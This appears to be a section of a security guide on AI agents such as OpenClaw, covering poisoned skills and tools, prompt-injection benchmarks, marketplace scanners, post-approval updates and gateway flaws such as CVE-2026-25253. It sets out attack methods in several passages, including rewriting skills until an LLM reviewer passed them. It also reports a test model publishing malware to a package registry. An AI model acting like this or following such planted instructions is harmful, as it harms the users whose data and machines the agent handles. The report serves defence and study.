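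Attacks succeeded 95.2% of the time when they poisoned a tool the agent already had, and 82.8% of the time when they poisoned a newly added one. The researchers suggest that agents, like people, scrutinise familiar things less. But the hidden instructions in existing tools were also disguised as routine maintenance, so the comparison can't separate the effect of familiarity from that of the disguise.

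They also tried a filter based on Llama Guard, a model that classifies harmful text. It lowered the success rate on GPT-4o only to 84.4%, probably because the hidden instructions looked like ordinary technical requirements. On Gemini 2.5 Pro the rate rose from 98.0% to 99.8%, and the researchers take this as a sign that such filters can backfire. But the rise is about three runs out of 160, so chance could explain it. All eight models were old when the paper was published, so these rates are a poor guide to current agents.

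*SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat newer models. It used 47 ordinary tasks, with 155 attacks built into the skills' instructions and surrounding files, such as helper scripts, memory and configuration. A program checked each run for evidence of the unsafe behaviour.

| Program | Model | Attack success rate | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Opus 4.6 | 15.5% | 40.0% |
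| Claude Code | GLM-5.1 | 33.5% | 37.4% |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3 Flash | 48.4% | 39.4% |
| Codex | GLM-5.1 | 50.3% | 36.1% |

The two GLM-5.1 rows show how much the program around the model matters. Comparing the first and third rows shows that an agent can be far more resistant to attack with little loss of usefulness. Some attacks used files that a skill's publisher might not control, so these rates cover more than hostile skills.

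The agents were most vulnerable to misleading examples, summaries and reference material, where attacks succeeded 58.7% of the time on average. Attacks that depended on tampered software tools succeeded much less often (19.2%). Jin and colleagues also tested two defences on 60 of the cases. A written policy about what to trust reduced the number of successful attacks, but also the number of tasks completed. Rules against risky tool calls blocked several of those calls but did not lower the overall attack success rate.

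A malicious skill can cause harm without giving the agent an order. Some OpenClaw skills can add guidance files to the context when the agent starts. In *Trojan's Whisper*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) wrote 26 skills whose guidance files describe harmful actions as normal practice. One presents the folders where Git keeps a project's history as clutter that is safe to delete. When the user later asks the agent to free some disk space, the agent deletes the history.

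Agents already handle vague requests badly, and here the attacker supplies the assumption the agent uses to interpret them. An investigator who overlooked the guidance file would conclude that the agent had simply misunderstood the request.

Across six models and 52 prompts, the attacks succeeded between 16.0% and 64.2% of the time, depending on the model. For ten of the skills, success meant that the agent took a harmful action, such as collecting credentials; for eight, that it gave unsafe advice; and for the other eight, that it inserted something like an advertisement. Only a DeepSeek model was also tested without the hostile skills. In half of the tests about persistent access, it still behaved in ways that counted as successful attacks, so the successes in that category can't all be attributed to the skills.

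They report that 94% of the skills evaded existing scanners. That rate applies to a capable attacker, since they used a language model as a security reviewer and rewrote each skill until it passed the review.

### How many skills are malicious

Estimates of the share of skills that are dangerous range from well under 1% to more than a third, partly because some studies count malicious skills, which are published to do harm, and others count vulnerable ones. A vulnerable skill may come from an honest publisher but has a weakness that someone else could exploit, such as containing a plain-text password or regularly reading public forum posts.

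*Agent Skills in the Wild*, published in January 2026, found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of the 31,132 skills it analyzed. In the later paper *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the first study, point out that its method couldn't tell malice from a developer's mistake or confirm that the suspicious code ever ran.

The later study was designed to settle both points. In January 2026 the team collected 98,380 skills from two sites that index public code, then used pattern matching and a language model to narrow them to 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated container with fake passwords as bait and recorded what it did. The team reviewed by hand the 762 that behaved suspiciously and confirmed that 157 were malicious. A single actor had published 54.1% of those 157. The true number of malicious skills is probably higher,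 because each run lasted at most 60 seconds and the first filter had excluded the other 94,093 skills.

Snyk's ToxicSkills study covered 3,984 skills as of 3 February. Automated checks found at least one critical-level issue in 534 of them, and the researchers confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand. They didn't have time to review everything the checks flagged, so 76 is a minimum.

Snyk's announcement of the study (Snyk, 2026) blurs the distinction between vulnerable and malicious skills. Its headline refers to 1,467 "malicious payloads" and to prompt injection in 36% of skills. In the technical report, 1,467 skills had a broader range of security issues, and the prompt injection detector flagged only 2.6% of the skills on ClawHub.

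*MalSkills* (March 2026) describes a detector that flagged 620 of about 150,000 skills from seven marketplaces. A manual review confirmed 400 of the 620 as malicious.

| Source | Skills | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 | At least one vulnerability | 26.1% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | At least one critical-level issue | 534 (13.4%) |
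| Koi, early February | 2,857 | Malicious | 341 (11.9%) |
| Koi, 16 February | Over 10,700 | Malicious | 824 (about 7.7%) |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | Confirmed malicious by hand | 76 (1.9%) |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 | Confirmed malicious by hand | 400 (about 0.3%) |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | Confirmed malicious by running and review | 157 (0.16%) |

Koi and Snyk studied the same marketplace in the same week, so the gap between 11.9% and 1.9% mostly reflects how much each team confirmed. The lower rates come from much larger collections, most of which ClawHavoc hadn't targeted in the same way. In Koi's figures, the number of malicious skills more than doubled in February while their share of the marketplace fell.

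A user's chance of installing malware depends on how many skills they install and how they choose them, so none of these percentages measures it directly. Ten skills picked at random would include at least one malicious skill about 17% of the time at Snyk's confirmed rate and 1.6% of the time at the rate in the last row. But people don't pick at random, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found no critical-level issues in the 100 most used skills on another marketplace, skills.sh. They still advise against treating popularity as proof of safety, because attackers can inflate download counts and several malicious skills had many downloads before they were removed.

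### What marketplace scanners catch

A marketplace can scan skills before anyone installs them. Koc and colleagues, of the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, compared three scanners on 67,453 ClawHub skills as they stood on 31 May 2026. VirusTotal runs about 70 antivirus engines on a skill's files. A static analyser searches code and text for risky patterns, such as exposed passwords. NVIDIA's SkillSpector combines fixed rules with a language model to judge what a skill's instructions and declared capabilities would allow an agent to do.

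At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of the skills, more than half. For 81.9% of those, only one scanner raised a flag. All three flagged 468 skills, which is 0.69% of the whole collection and 1.31% of the flagged skills. (*Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* gives the 81.9% and the 0.69% as if both were shares of the flagged skills.)

Much of this disagreement is unavoidable because the scanners flag skills at very different rates. SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of all skills, VirusTotal 7.7% and the static analyser 6.6%. Even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that the other two did, at least 70% of the flagged skills would still have been flagged by only one scanner. But the scanners also agreed little more often than they would by chance. No pair scored above 0.082 on Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

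The scanners disagree largely because they look for different things. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub's own review judged malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14. But of the 25,504 skills that the review called "suspicious", SkillSpector flagged 75.3% and VirusTotal 12.7%. A marketplace that relied on only one of these scanners would miss most of what the other finds.

SkillSpector also flagged about a third of the skills that the review passed as clean, including the one that copies meeting notes. A flag on one of these skills means that it has a lot of access, which its job may require. The comparison therefore doesn't show that half of ClawHub is dangerous.

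It also doesn't show which scanner is right. ClawHub's verdicts come from an automated review, nearly always by GPT-5.5, which takes the scanners' results as input. The researchers haven't released human verdicts to check the review against, so a malicious skill that it wrongly passed would count as clean.

Other work shows that malicious skills do get through marketplace checks. Of the 400 that *MalSkills* confirmed, 262 were in three marketplaces that claimed to run security checks. Unit 42 found five harmful skills still available on ClawHub between February and May. One had 22 megabytes of filler after the malicious command, which made the file too large for many scanners to process. Another used almost the same fake requirement as ClawHavoc, months after Koi described it.

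Human reviewers could catch some of these, but at ten minutes per skill, checking all 35,600 flagged skills would take one person nearly 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work. *SkillScreen* (October 2026) describes a way to reduce the load, in which a model scores each skill's main text and only those with high scores go to a person. One of its tests keeps each family of similar skills entirely in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise, a detector could score well because it had already seen near-copies of the test skills, which a campaign such as ClawHavoc produces by the hundreds. *SkillScreen* doesn't cover harmful behaviour that exists only in a skill's code, which needs a separate check of the whole package.

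### What marketplaces have changed

After the February reports, ClawHub began screening skills with VirusTotal and its own review system, ClawScan, and blocking downloads of those flagged as malicious. On 1 June it announced a partnership with NVIDIA to run SkillSpector on all skills and document what each one does. OpenClaw also deleted the five skills reported by Unit 42 and banned the accounts behind them.

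ClawHub's review classified 0.3% of skills as malicious in May, compared with the 11.9% that Koi had found in February. The screening may have helped, but its effect can't be measured from these figures because the marketplace had grown more than twentyfold in the meantime and Koi used a different method.

Removing a skill from one marketplace leaves any copies elsewhere in place. After ClawHub took down skills closely related to ClawHavoc, the security company Trend Micro found copies on two other skill sites and in OpenClaw's own code repository.

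Koc and colleagues list digital signatures as proposed for ClawHub but not yet in use. With a signature, the owner of the invoice firm could check who had published the PDF skill and whether anyone had altered it since, but she would still have to decide whether to trust the publisher.

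## Dependencies and updates that turn malicious after approval

Suppose the invoice firm's owner had her PDF skill inspected before installing it, and the inspection found nothing wrong. While the agent keeps using the skill, its publisher may release an update, a web page it links to may change, or a criminal may take over a library it depends on.

Programmers call it a "time-of-check to time-of-use" problem when a component changes after someone has checked it, but programs still use it under the old approval. An attacker who can make such a change doesn't have to fool the reviewer, because they can submit a harmless version, wait until enough people have installed it, and then make it malicious.

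### A web page that changed after the scan

In June 2026 AIR, a company that sells security for agent add-ons, tried this with a harmless payload. The experiment used a skill for building a company's landing page with Stitch, a Google design tool (The Hacker News, 2026).

1. AIR submitted the skill to a public collection of 156 skills on GitHub. The collection had about 36,000 stars (GitHub's version of likes), and its maintainers accepted the skill after a few days.
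2. AIR advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.
3. The skill told agents to install Stitch's software by following the documentation at a link. AIR owned the linked domain, but at first the link led to Google's real documentation.
4. Once the skill had spread, AIR replaced the page with one that told agents to download and run a script. The script sent AIR the user's email address and did nothing else.

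Every scanner that AIR tried had passed the skill. The scanners examined the submitted files, and the page wasn't among them.

A better scanner would have found very little in the files. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) found no malicious line in the skill's main file. The file contained instructions for the agent to treat the online documentation as "the ground truth", install missing software itself and not bother the user with technicalities. Hoppe points out that an honest guide to new software would give much the same advice. Only the documentation's address was wrong, and a reviewer would have to know where Google keeps its documentation to notice the error.

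AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. Nobody has confirmed that number, and AIR was launching its own marketplace of vetted skills at the time. The method is better supported, because others had independently demonstrated the same blind spot, according to The Hacker News.

Linked pages can also turn malicious without the skill's author intending it. Documentation writers often make up a domain as an example, and someone else can later put a scam there. Ahmed (2026), in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams*, reports that the company Manifold Security found such domains in 349 skills and in 359,000 files on GitHub. One domain now shows Windows users a fake prompt designed to get a malicious command onto their computers, according to The Hacker News' *Placeholder third-party[.]com Referenced Across 1,700+ Repositories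 Now Serves Malicious Content* (2026). An agent may never open a link that appears only in an example, so the number of skills containing these domains is a poor guide to how many agents were harmed.

### Cloned skills that later gained malicious code

An attacker can also change the skill itself. In August 2026 the research group Zenity Labs reported that attackers had copied existing skills, published the copies and later added code that steals credentials. Zenity's figures include dozens of dangerous variants and 1.7 million downloads for one family of skills, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*.

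Copying saves the attacker from writing something useful, and a clone that starts out clean can pass a scan and collect good reviews. The 1.7 million downloads are Zenity's own count, and there were probably far fewer victims, because one person or automated system can download a skill many times. Anyone who installed a clean copy and never updated it would also have avoided the malicious code.

Attackers can also take over an established skill. AIR claims that takeovers of the repositories behind 925 skills affected 134,000 agents. If this is right, a publisher's long and honest record is poor protection, because someone else may now control the repository.

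### Tool descriptions that changed after consent

The publisher of an MCP server may not even need to release an update. The server sends its tool descriptions to the agent when they connect, so it can send different ones next time.

The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this in April 2025 with an agent connected to a genuine server for WhatsApp and a second server that offered a harmless "fact of the day" tool. After the user approved that tool, the second server changed the tool's description. The new text led the agent to send the user's message history to the attacker through the genuine, unmodified WhatsApp tool.

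The program that runs the agent can guard against this by saving the approved description and asking the user to approve it again if the text changes. But if the server runs on the publisher's machines, the publisher can change the code without changing the description, and the user has no way to see this.

### Plugin4Shell and the pins that agents didn't verify

The usual way to guard against unwanted changes is to pin a component to one approved version. Plugin marketplaces for coding agents do this with a commit hash, a 40-character string that Git calculates from the contents of a version. Any change to the code produces a new version with a different hash.

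In May 2026, researchers at AIR found that four coding agents asked Git for the pinned version but never checked that they had received it. Some Git hosts allow a branch, which is a separate line of development, to have a name that looks exactly like a hash. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore direct the request to a branch with different code. The agent would install that code and report that it had installed the approved version. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, had a variant of the flaw involving a different name.

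AIR reported the flaw to the four companies in June and published it as Plugin4Shell on 17 September. Constantin's *Plugin4Shell* (2026) describes the repair as one line of code that compares the installed version with the pin and stops if they differ. Digital Matters checked the companies' responses against their public pages on 27 September (*Plugin4Shell*, 2026).

| Agent | Response by late September 2026 |
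|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179, released in June |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0, and AIR verified the fix in August |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft had released no known fix |
| Gemini CLI | Google declined to fix it because it is retiring the program |

OpenAI's changelog mentions the fix, but Anthropic's release notes do not. The version number for Claude Code therefore comes from AIR, which says Anthropic confirmed it.

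AIR's *Plugin4Shell* calls the attack "zero-click" and puts the number of affected agents in the millions. "Zero-click" is a fair description for some agents, because Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default (Trent, 2026, *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*). An attacker could therefore replace a plugin that someone had installed long before. The figure of millions is at most the number of agents that had the flaw. To exploit it, an attacker has to control the repository of a plugin that the victim uses, and AIR says that a marketplace can block the branch-name variant by accepting only plugins hosted on GitHub, which rejects such names.

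### Axios and the packages underneath

OpenClaw and its extensions also rely on ordinary software packages, which their developers download from public registries. The main JavaScript registry, npm, hosts Axios, a popular library for sending web requests.

In early 2026 an attacker obtained an Axios maintainer's publishing credentials and released a malicious version of the npm package. npm packages can run a script during installation, and this one downloaded a trojan that gave the attacker remote control of Windows, macOS and Linux machines. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* reports that the attack reached environments where OpenClaw was deployed, and that the security product OneSEC detected the malicious code running on affected machines. It gives no count of affected OpenClaw installations, so the case is evidence that this kind of attack works,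 but it gives little indication of how many owners were harmed.

The language model played no part in the Axios attack. An owner who chose every skill carefully and used a model that resists every injection could still have installed the trojan.

One compromised package can lead to others, because an attacker who steals package registry credentials can publish malicious releases under the victim's name. In September, attackers used compromised packages from MemTensor to steal several kinds of developers' credentials, including those for package registries, according to The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026). Trent describes a case, reported by the security company Mandiant, in which an attacker hijacked a session with an AI coding assistant and the assistant recommended a poisoned Python package. After stealing credentials,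 the attacker released a worm that spread through about 100 of the victim company's internal repositories and poisoned one of the company's own packages.

### Packages that didn't exist when someone named them

Coding models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can register such a name and wait for a person or an agent to install it. In this variant, there is no package for a reviewer to check when the model writes the name.

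Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models to measure how often models recommend packages that don't exist (*We Have a Package for You!*, 2025). On average, at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7% of those recommended by open models did not exist. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names. Yang, Yang and colleagues stress in *SoK* (2026) that the same invented names recur across models and prompts, which makes them predictable enough for an attacker to register in advance.

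The models in that study are now old, so its percentages are a poor guide to how current models behave. A newer test measured a closely related problem, in which companies' own documentation names packages or domains that nobody has registered. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) describes how researchers at an Israeli startup scanned 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology companies for files that help AI agents use their products. On 120 sites, or about 2% of the domains, a file pointed to at least one unregistered name.

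The researchers registered a handful of the names and published packages that contacted their server when run. A machine at a Fortune 500 company contacted it within an hour, and a few dozen others followed. The packages also recorded which programs had started the installation, including Claude, Codex and Nous Research's Hermes agent. The test shows that current agents will follow a document's instruction to install a package, even when its name has only just been registered. The 2% figure does not measure how often models invent names.

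### Dependencies that an agent picks while it runs

Developers of ordinary software can list its components in a software bill of materials before they release it, and security teams can check each entry for known problems. Yang and colleagues argue that such a list can't be complete for an agent, because the agent chooses some of its components while it works.

In one example, someone asks an agent to book a trip to a conference in Berlin. The agent searches the web for hotels and finds a blog post that describes a corporate discount. To claim the discount, the agent downloads and runs a Python library that the post suggests. Nobody could have put the library on a list beforehand, since the agent only learned of it from the post.

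Yang and colleagues slightly overstate the contrast with older software. An ordinary installation can also fetch a version that didn't exist when the developer tested the program, as the Axios case shows. But there the developer chose the library, while the travel agent picks it because of a stranger's text. Yang and colleagues also treat the blog post itself as a dependency. By that reasoning, every supplier's email is part of the invoice agent's supply chain, and "supply-chain compromise" covers prompt injection too.

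The paper argues this but does not measure how often agents add components while they run. An owner can also limit the problem by forbidding the agent to install anything during a task. This would barely affect the invoice agent, which needs the same few tools every day, but it would hinder a coding agent much more, since installing packages is part of its work. A company could instead let the coding agent install packages only from an approved internal collection, which would stop it from installing a package with an invented name.

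Even a complete list wouldn't stop a manipulated agent from doing harm with a legitimate tool, as Yang and colleagues point out.

### What each remedy catches

If an owner saves the hash of each approved file, whether or not it is a plugin, a program can recalculate the hash before every use and refuse to run a file that has changed. The *signatures* proposed for ClawHub depend on a secret key that only the publisher should hold. A *provenance record* states which source code and build process produced a file. In a *revocation*, the marketplace or registry withdraws a version and tells existing installations to stop using it.

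| Remedy | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Locked version with a verified hash | Any change to the approved files | Linked pages, remote servers, and malicious code that was there from the start |
| Publisher's signature | A release by someone who lacks the publisher's key | A publisher who turns malicious or loses control of the key |
| Provenance record | A release that bypassed the project's normal build process | Malicious code that someone added to the source |
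| Delayed update | A bad release that others discover during the delay | Code that stays dormant for longer, and pages that change without a release |
| Revocation | A known bad version that is still installed | Anything it stole before the withdrawal |

Checking the hash would have stopped the Plugin4Shell swap, and it would have kept the malicious Axios release off machines that had locked an earlier version. A new installation with no lock could still have fetched that release. The lock also has to cover the dependencies of other packages, or an attacker can change one of those instead.

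Signatures and provenance records would help against an attacker who has stolen only a registry password, provided the installer rejects releases that lack them. They would have helped less against the worm in the Mandiant case if the company's own systems had built and signed the malicious package.

AIR's landing-page skill would have passed hash, signature and provenance checks because its files never changed. Preventing the attack would require either putting the documentation inside the skill, where the hash covers it, or giving the agent a rule against following installation instructions from unapproved sites. The Hacker News advises vetting whatever a skill points to and checking it again when it changes.

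Revocation is the only remedy in the table that helps after a bad version has arrived, but it only works if somebody acts. Hoppe found AIR's skill still available on GitHub in September, three months after AIR had revealed what it was. A revocation notice also has to reach owners who have turned updates off, so it needs a channel separate from updates. After a credential theft, the owner has to change the passwords as well.

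### Whether to update at once or wait

In its March alert, CNCERT/CC advised OpenClaw users to turn off automatic updates for extensions and to install security patches promptly. Both pieces of advice make sense, but users often can't tell whether an update contains a fix or an attack.

A rough calculation helps. Let *m* be the chance that an update is malicious and *q* the chance that someone discovers this during a delay of *d* days. Let *f* be the chance that the update repairs a flaw that attackers could use, and *r* the chance per day that one of them uses it against this owner. If both kinds of attack would do equal damage, waiting is better when

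*m* × *q* > *f* × *r* × *d*.

Suppose one in a thousand updates to the PDF skill is malicious, and waiting a week would reveal 90% of those. Waiting then avoids a 0.09% risk of installing a malicious update. If 2% of updates fix an exploitable flaw and the daily chance of an attack on such a flaw is 0.1%, waiting a week adds a 0.014% risk of attack, so the owner should wait. For a gateway open to the internet, one in 10,000 updates might be malicious, 20% might fix an exploitable flaw, and the daily chance of attack might be 1%. Waiting a week would then avoid a 0.009% risk but add a 1.4% risk, so the owner should update immediately.

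These numbers are made up, but they show why CNCERT/CC's advice can differ for extensions and for the agent itself. Both parts of that advice applied to Plugin4Shell. Users of Claude Code and Codex had to update the agent to get the fix, and until they did, automatic plugin updates allowed a plugin to be swapped without the user clicking anything. Trent recommends turning off automatic updates wherever the agent's verification is incomplete.

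Installing only the updates labelled as security fixes is a risky compromise because the labels are unreliable. A user who relied on Anthropic's release notes, for instance, could have skipped the repaired version of Claude Code. An attacker can also label a malicious release an urgent fix.

Even a short delay before installing new packages can be enough when a registry removes malware quickly. Trent recounts an incident that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. A test of Claude Mythos 5 was not properly cut off from the internet, and the model published a package containing malware to the Python registry. Fifteen real systems ran the package during the hour or so it was available. A rule against installing packages less than a day old would have protected them.

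Turning off automatic updates also means someone has to remember to look for new versions. A marketplace can take over part of that work by checking each update before anyone receives it. In November 2026, WordPress stopped backdoored releases of six plugins this way, according to The Hacker News' *WordPress Blocks Six Backdoored WP Connect Plugins Before Malicious Releases Go Live* (2026). Sites that used those plugins could leave automatic updates on without receiving the backdoor.

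## How deployment and configuration open an agent to attack

An owner who vets every extension and update can still lose her files through bugs or insecure settings in the software that runs the agent. An attacker who can send commands to the gateway doesn't need to hide an instruction in an invoice and hope that the model follows it.

Attackers look for such openings. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, quotes a team that set up a decoy gateway on OpenClaw's default port and saw the first probes within minutes. Some visitors tried prompt injection, while the more sophisticated ones ignored the model and tried to bypass the login on the gateway's command interface. Another decoy, run by the SANS Internet Storm Center, recorded only 52 requests that mentioned OpenClaw or other AI services between 10 March and 13 April 2026.

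### Ordinary flaws with more authority behind them

Most of these flaws are familiar. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) examined 295 security advisories that mentioned LLM components, published between January 2025 and January 2026. They found no new class of coding error. The most common error was code injection, where a program runs an attacker's text as code, which long predates language models.

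The same fault can do more damage in an agent than in an ordinary website. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the runtime, the code between the model and the computer. The runtime assembles the prompt, reads the model's reply, selects a tool, checks permissions and writes to memory. Every part runs with the agent's full privileges, so a fault in one part isn't confined to it. A faulty file check in a website's picture gallery might let a visitor read the web server's files. In the invoice firm's agent, the same fault could give an attacker access to everything the owner's login can open, including the customer file.

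A well-behaved model gives little protection against deployment flaws, because the code connecting the components can be wrong even when each component is sound. Zhang and colleagues give hypothetical examples in which the model refuses a dangerous request but the runtime discards the refusal, or a harmless skill's setup script runs before the permission check.

### Where the gateway listens

The first setting is the network address on which the gateway accepts connections. With the loopback address, 127.0.0.1, the gateway accepts connections only from the same computer. With 0.0.0.0, it accepts them through every network the computer is on, which on a rented cloud server often includes the public internet.

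OpenClaw's gateway uses loopback by default on an ordinary computer. In a container (a packaged environment that holds a program and everything it needs), the default is 0.0.0.0, according to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*. Whether outsiders can then reach the gateway depends on which ports the owner publishes and how the network is set up.

Many owners change the setting to use the agent from a phone. Cruz reports that in early 2026, owners who chose the "LAN" option and opened the agent's web page from outside got an error. The error message recommended a secure connection but also named a setting that would turn off the check. Other owners put a reverse proxy, a program that accepts outside requests and passes them on, in front of the gateway. Every request then seemed to come from the gateway's own computer, so the gateway could treat strangers as local users.

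The safe choice is to keep the agent on loopback and connect through a private network or an encrypted tunnel. An owner who must open the port should use a firewall to admit only a few known addresses. But Docker, the usual software for running containers, sends traffic along a route that ordinary firewall rules may not cover, so a port the owner has blocked could still be open. The owner should test it from outside.

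Other programs around the agent need the same care. ClawBeat's *Finding Nemo(Claw)* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Dark Reading article, describes a flaw in Nvidia's NemoClaw, a tool for deploying OpenClaw. NemoClaw set the local model server to listen on every network without a password. A hostile web page could then reach the server through a visitor's browser and change the template that turns the agent's messages into model input. This would add the attacker's instructions to every later conversation without the agent or its user seeing them. By late August there was a fix for macOS and Linux but not for Windows.

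### Whom the gateway accepts

The second setting controls who may log in. OpenClaw's gateway normally requires a token or a password, but Cruz found that in early 2026 it accepted the one-letter token "a". An attacker could guess a single lower-case letter in at most 26 tries. The safe choice is a long random token, which OpenClaw can generate.

The token also can't be limited to certain permissions, so anyone who holds it can send requests to the agent as its owner, approve new devices and change the settings. OpenClaw adds a second check called device pairing, in which each new browser or phone has its own key and the owner approves it once. Connections from the same computer are approved automatically, so a proxy that makes strangers' connections look local can also let them skip the owner's approval.

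Separate sessions don't create a security boundary between an agent's users, though they are easy to mistake for one. If the invoice firm's owner and her bookkeeper share a gateway, each can have a separate conversation with the agent. But the session key only selects the conversation, and OpenClaw warns that it doesn't authenticate the person using it. The bookkeeper could ask for anything the agent can reach, including files the owner never meant to share. People who don't fully trust each other need separate gateways, under separate operating-system accounts or on separate machines.

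An attacker can also reach an agent through a chat channel, which needs no open port. OpenClaw's *Security* explains that, by default, most channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code and don't process the message. If the owner turns this off, anyone who finds the account can give the agent orders. OpenClaw's advice on what to fix first puts open chat access to an agent with tools ahead of a gateway exposed to the internet.

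### What a caller can do once inside

Default permissions determine how much damage an intruder can do. By default, OpenClaw version 2026.9.3 still ran commands without approval, a setting its interface labelled "Default (Full Access)", according to ClawBeat's *I Gave OpenClaw Access to My Mac* (2026), a summary of a user's test. An agent with the messaging tool can also, by default, send messages through any connected chat service, so an intruder who got in through Telegram could have a customer file sent out through WhatsApp. The safer settings require approval for commands and confine messages to the current conversation. OpenClaw's developers describe approvals as a guardrail for the owner's intentions and recommend separate machines or accounts to keep out hostile users.

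An agent needs passwords and keys for every service it uses. Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem* criticises OpenClaw for storing every API key in one plaintext file that every skill can read. The ClawHavoc malware targeted this file. The secrets are slightly less concentrated than the criticism suggests, since OpenClaw lists several storage locations, with separate files for WhatsApp logins and AI model keys. But separate files offer little protection if an intruder can run commands under the login that reads them all.

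OpenClaw 2.0, released in August 2026, added a protected store for credentials but doesn't encrypt them on disk, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026). Encryption would help if someone stole the disk, but it would help less if an intruder controlled the agent, because the agent has to be able to decrypt its own keys. Auth0, which sells identity software, argues for delegated access instead of better storage. The owner can at least make the files unreadable to other accounts on the computer and give the agent keys that grant access only to what it needs. For example, the invoice agent's email key shouldn't also give access to the firm's bank account.

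Isolation is also up to the owner. OpenClaw runs tools for the main session on the host unless the owner sets up a sandbox, and the new sandbox for untrusted code in version 2.0 is also off by default. If her settings direct commands to the sandbox while sandbox mode is off, the commands run on the host, so she can think they are isolated when they aren't. OpenClaw's built-in security audit checks for this mismatch. The safe arrangement is a working sandbox, or a separate machine that never held the customer file.

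### Errors and logs that leak

Programs write a lot of text that their owners seldom read, and some of it contains secrets. In one advisory studied by Zhang and colleagues, OpenClaw wrote a Telegram web address into an error message. Programs control a Telegram bot through addresses that contain the bot's token, so anyone who reads one may be able to take over the bot.

Logs can also carry an attack into the agent. Another advisory describes how OpenClaw recorded a header, a line of technical information sent with a web request, in a log that the model could later read. A stranger could write an instruction in the header and wait for the agent to read the log. In a third case, OpenClaw put the name of the working folder into the system prompt without cleaning it, so anyone who could choose that name could add text to the agent's standing instructions. Both flaws were coding errors that allowed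 prompt injection.

The remedies are to remove secrets before writing a log, to restrict who can read it, and to treat its contents as untrusted when the agent reads it. The gateway can also announce its presence to other devices on the local network. In "full" mode, the announcement includes a file path that reveals the owner's username. "Minimal" mode omits the path, and turning announcements off is safer still.

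### A link that gave away the gateway

A flaw can leave an agent open to attack even when its owner has chosen the right network setting. CVE-2026-25253 was such a flaw in OpenClaw's Control UI, the web page for managing the agent. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) outlines an attack.

1. The owner's browser has the gateway's token saved, so that she doesn't have to type it each time.
2. An attacker gets her to click a link or visit a malicious site. The link opens her Control UI, but contains the address of the attacker's server as the gateway to use.
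3. The page accepts the address and connects to it at once, without asking her.
4. As part of connecting, the page sends the saved token to the attacker.
5. The attacker uses the token to log in to her real gateway, loosens its restrictions and runs commands on her computer.

Even a gateway that listened only on loopback was vulnerable, because the user's browser, running on the same computer, could connect to it when the attacker couldn't do so directly. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) classifies the flaw as cross-site WebSocket hijacking, in which a hostile page uses the visitor's browser to open a connection.

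The flaw has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. OpenClaw fixed it in version 2026.1.29, released on 30 January 2026, according to The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026). According to GCVE (2026), an assessment four days later by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, rated the possible technical impact as "total" and recorded a demonstration of the attack but no actual attacks. Anyone still running an older version should update. An owner who may have clicked such a link should also replace the token, because a stolen token can still work after the update.

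A second part of OpenClaw, which the earlier fix had not covered, was soon found to trust outside addresses too. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26322* (2026) describes how one of the agent's tools could supply a gateway address without enough restriction, letting someone else choose the server OpenClaw would try to connect to. The fix is linked to version 2026.2.14.

### Six hundred advisories in fifteen weeks

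OpenClaw published 602 security advisories between 31 January and 15 May 2026, nearly six a day. Zhang and colleagues at the University at Buffalo collected them all, then set aside 130 because they couldn't find the change that fixed the flaw and 26 because the affected files contained no JavaScript or TypeScript to scan. Of the remaining 446, 12 were critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low in severity.

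The largest class, with 77 advisories, was authorization bypass, in which a caller can get around the program's checks on what the caller may do. Path traversal, in which a crafted file name leads outside the permitted folder, came next with 31, followed by command injection with 30. Another 20 were server-side request forgeries, which let an outsider make the agent's computer fetch an address the outsider chooses, perhaps one on a private network.

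A flaw enters the count only if someone finds and reports it, so the total doesn't show that OpenClaw is worse written than other agents. OpenClaw was extremely popular, and people were using AI to search it for flaws. By mid-February, the security company AISLE had used its own AI system to find 15 of the 73 flaws disclosed up to then. The advisories do at least show that a fast-growing agent can contain many mistakes, and that an owner who wants to stay safe has to install many updates.

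Zhang and colleagues then tested whether automatic scanners could find such mistakes. They used Semgrep, which searches code for risky patterns, and CodeQL, which also analyses how parts of a program relate. They wrote extra rules based on 229 advisories from before 1 April and tested them on 217 later ones they hadn't looked at while writing the rules.

| Scanner | Flaws found with standard rules | With agent-specific rules added |
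|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 21.7% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL | 13.8% | 75.1% |

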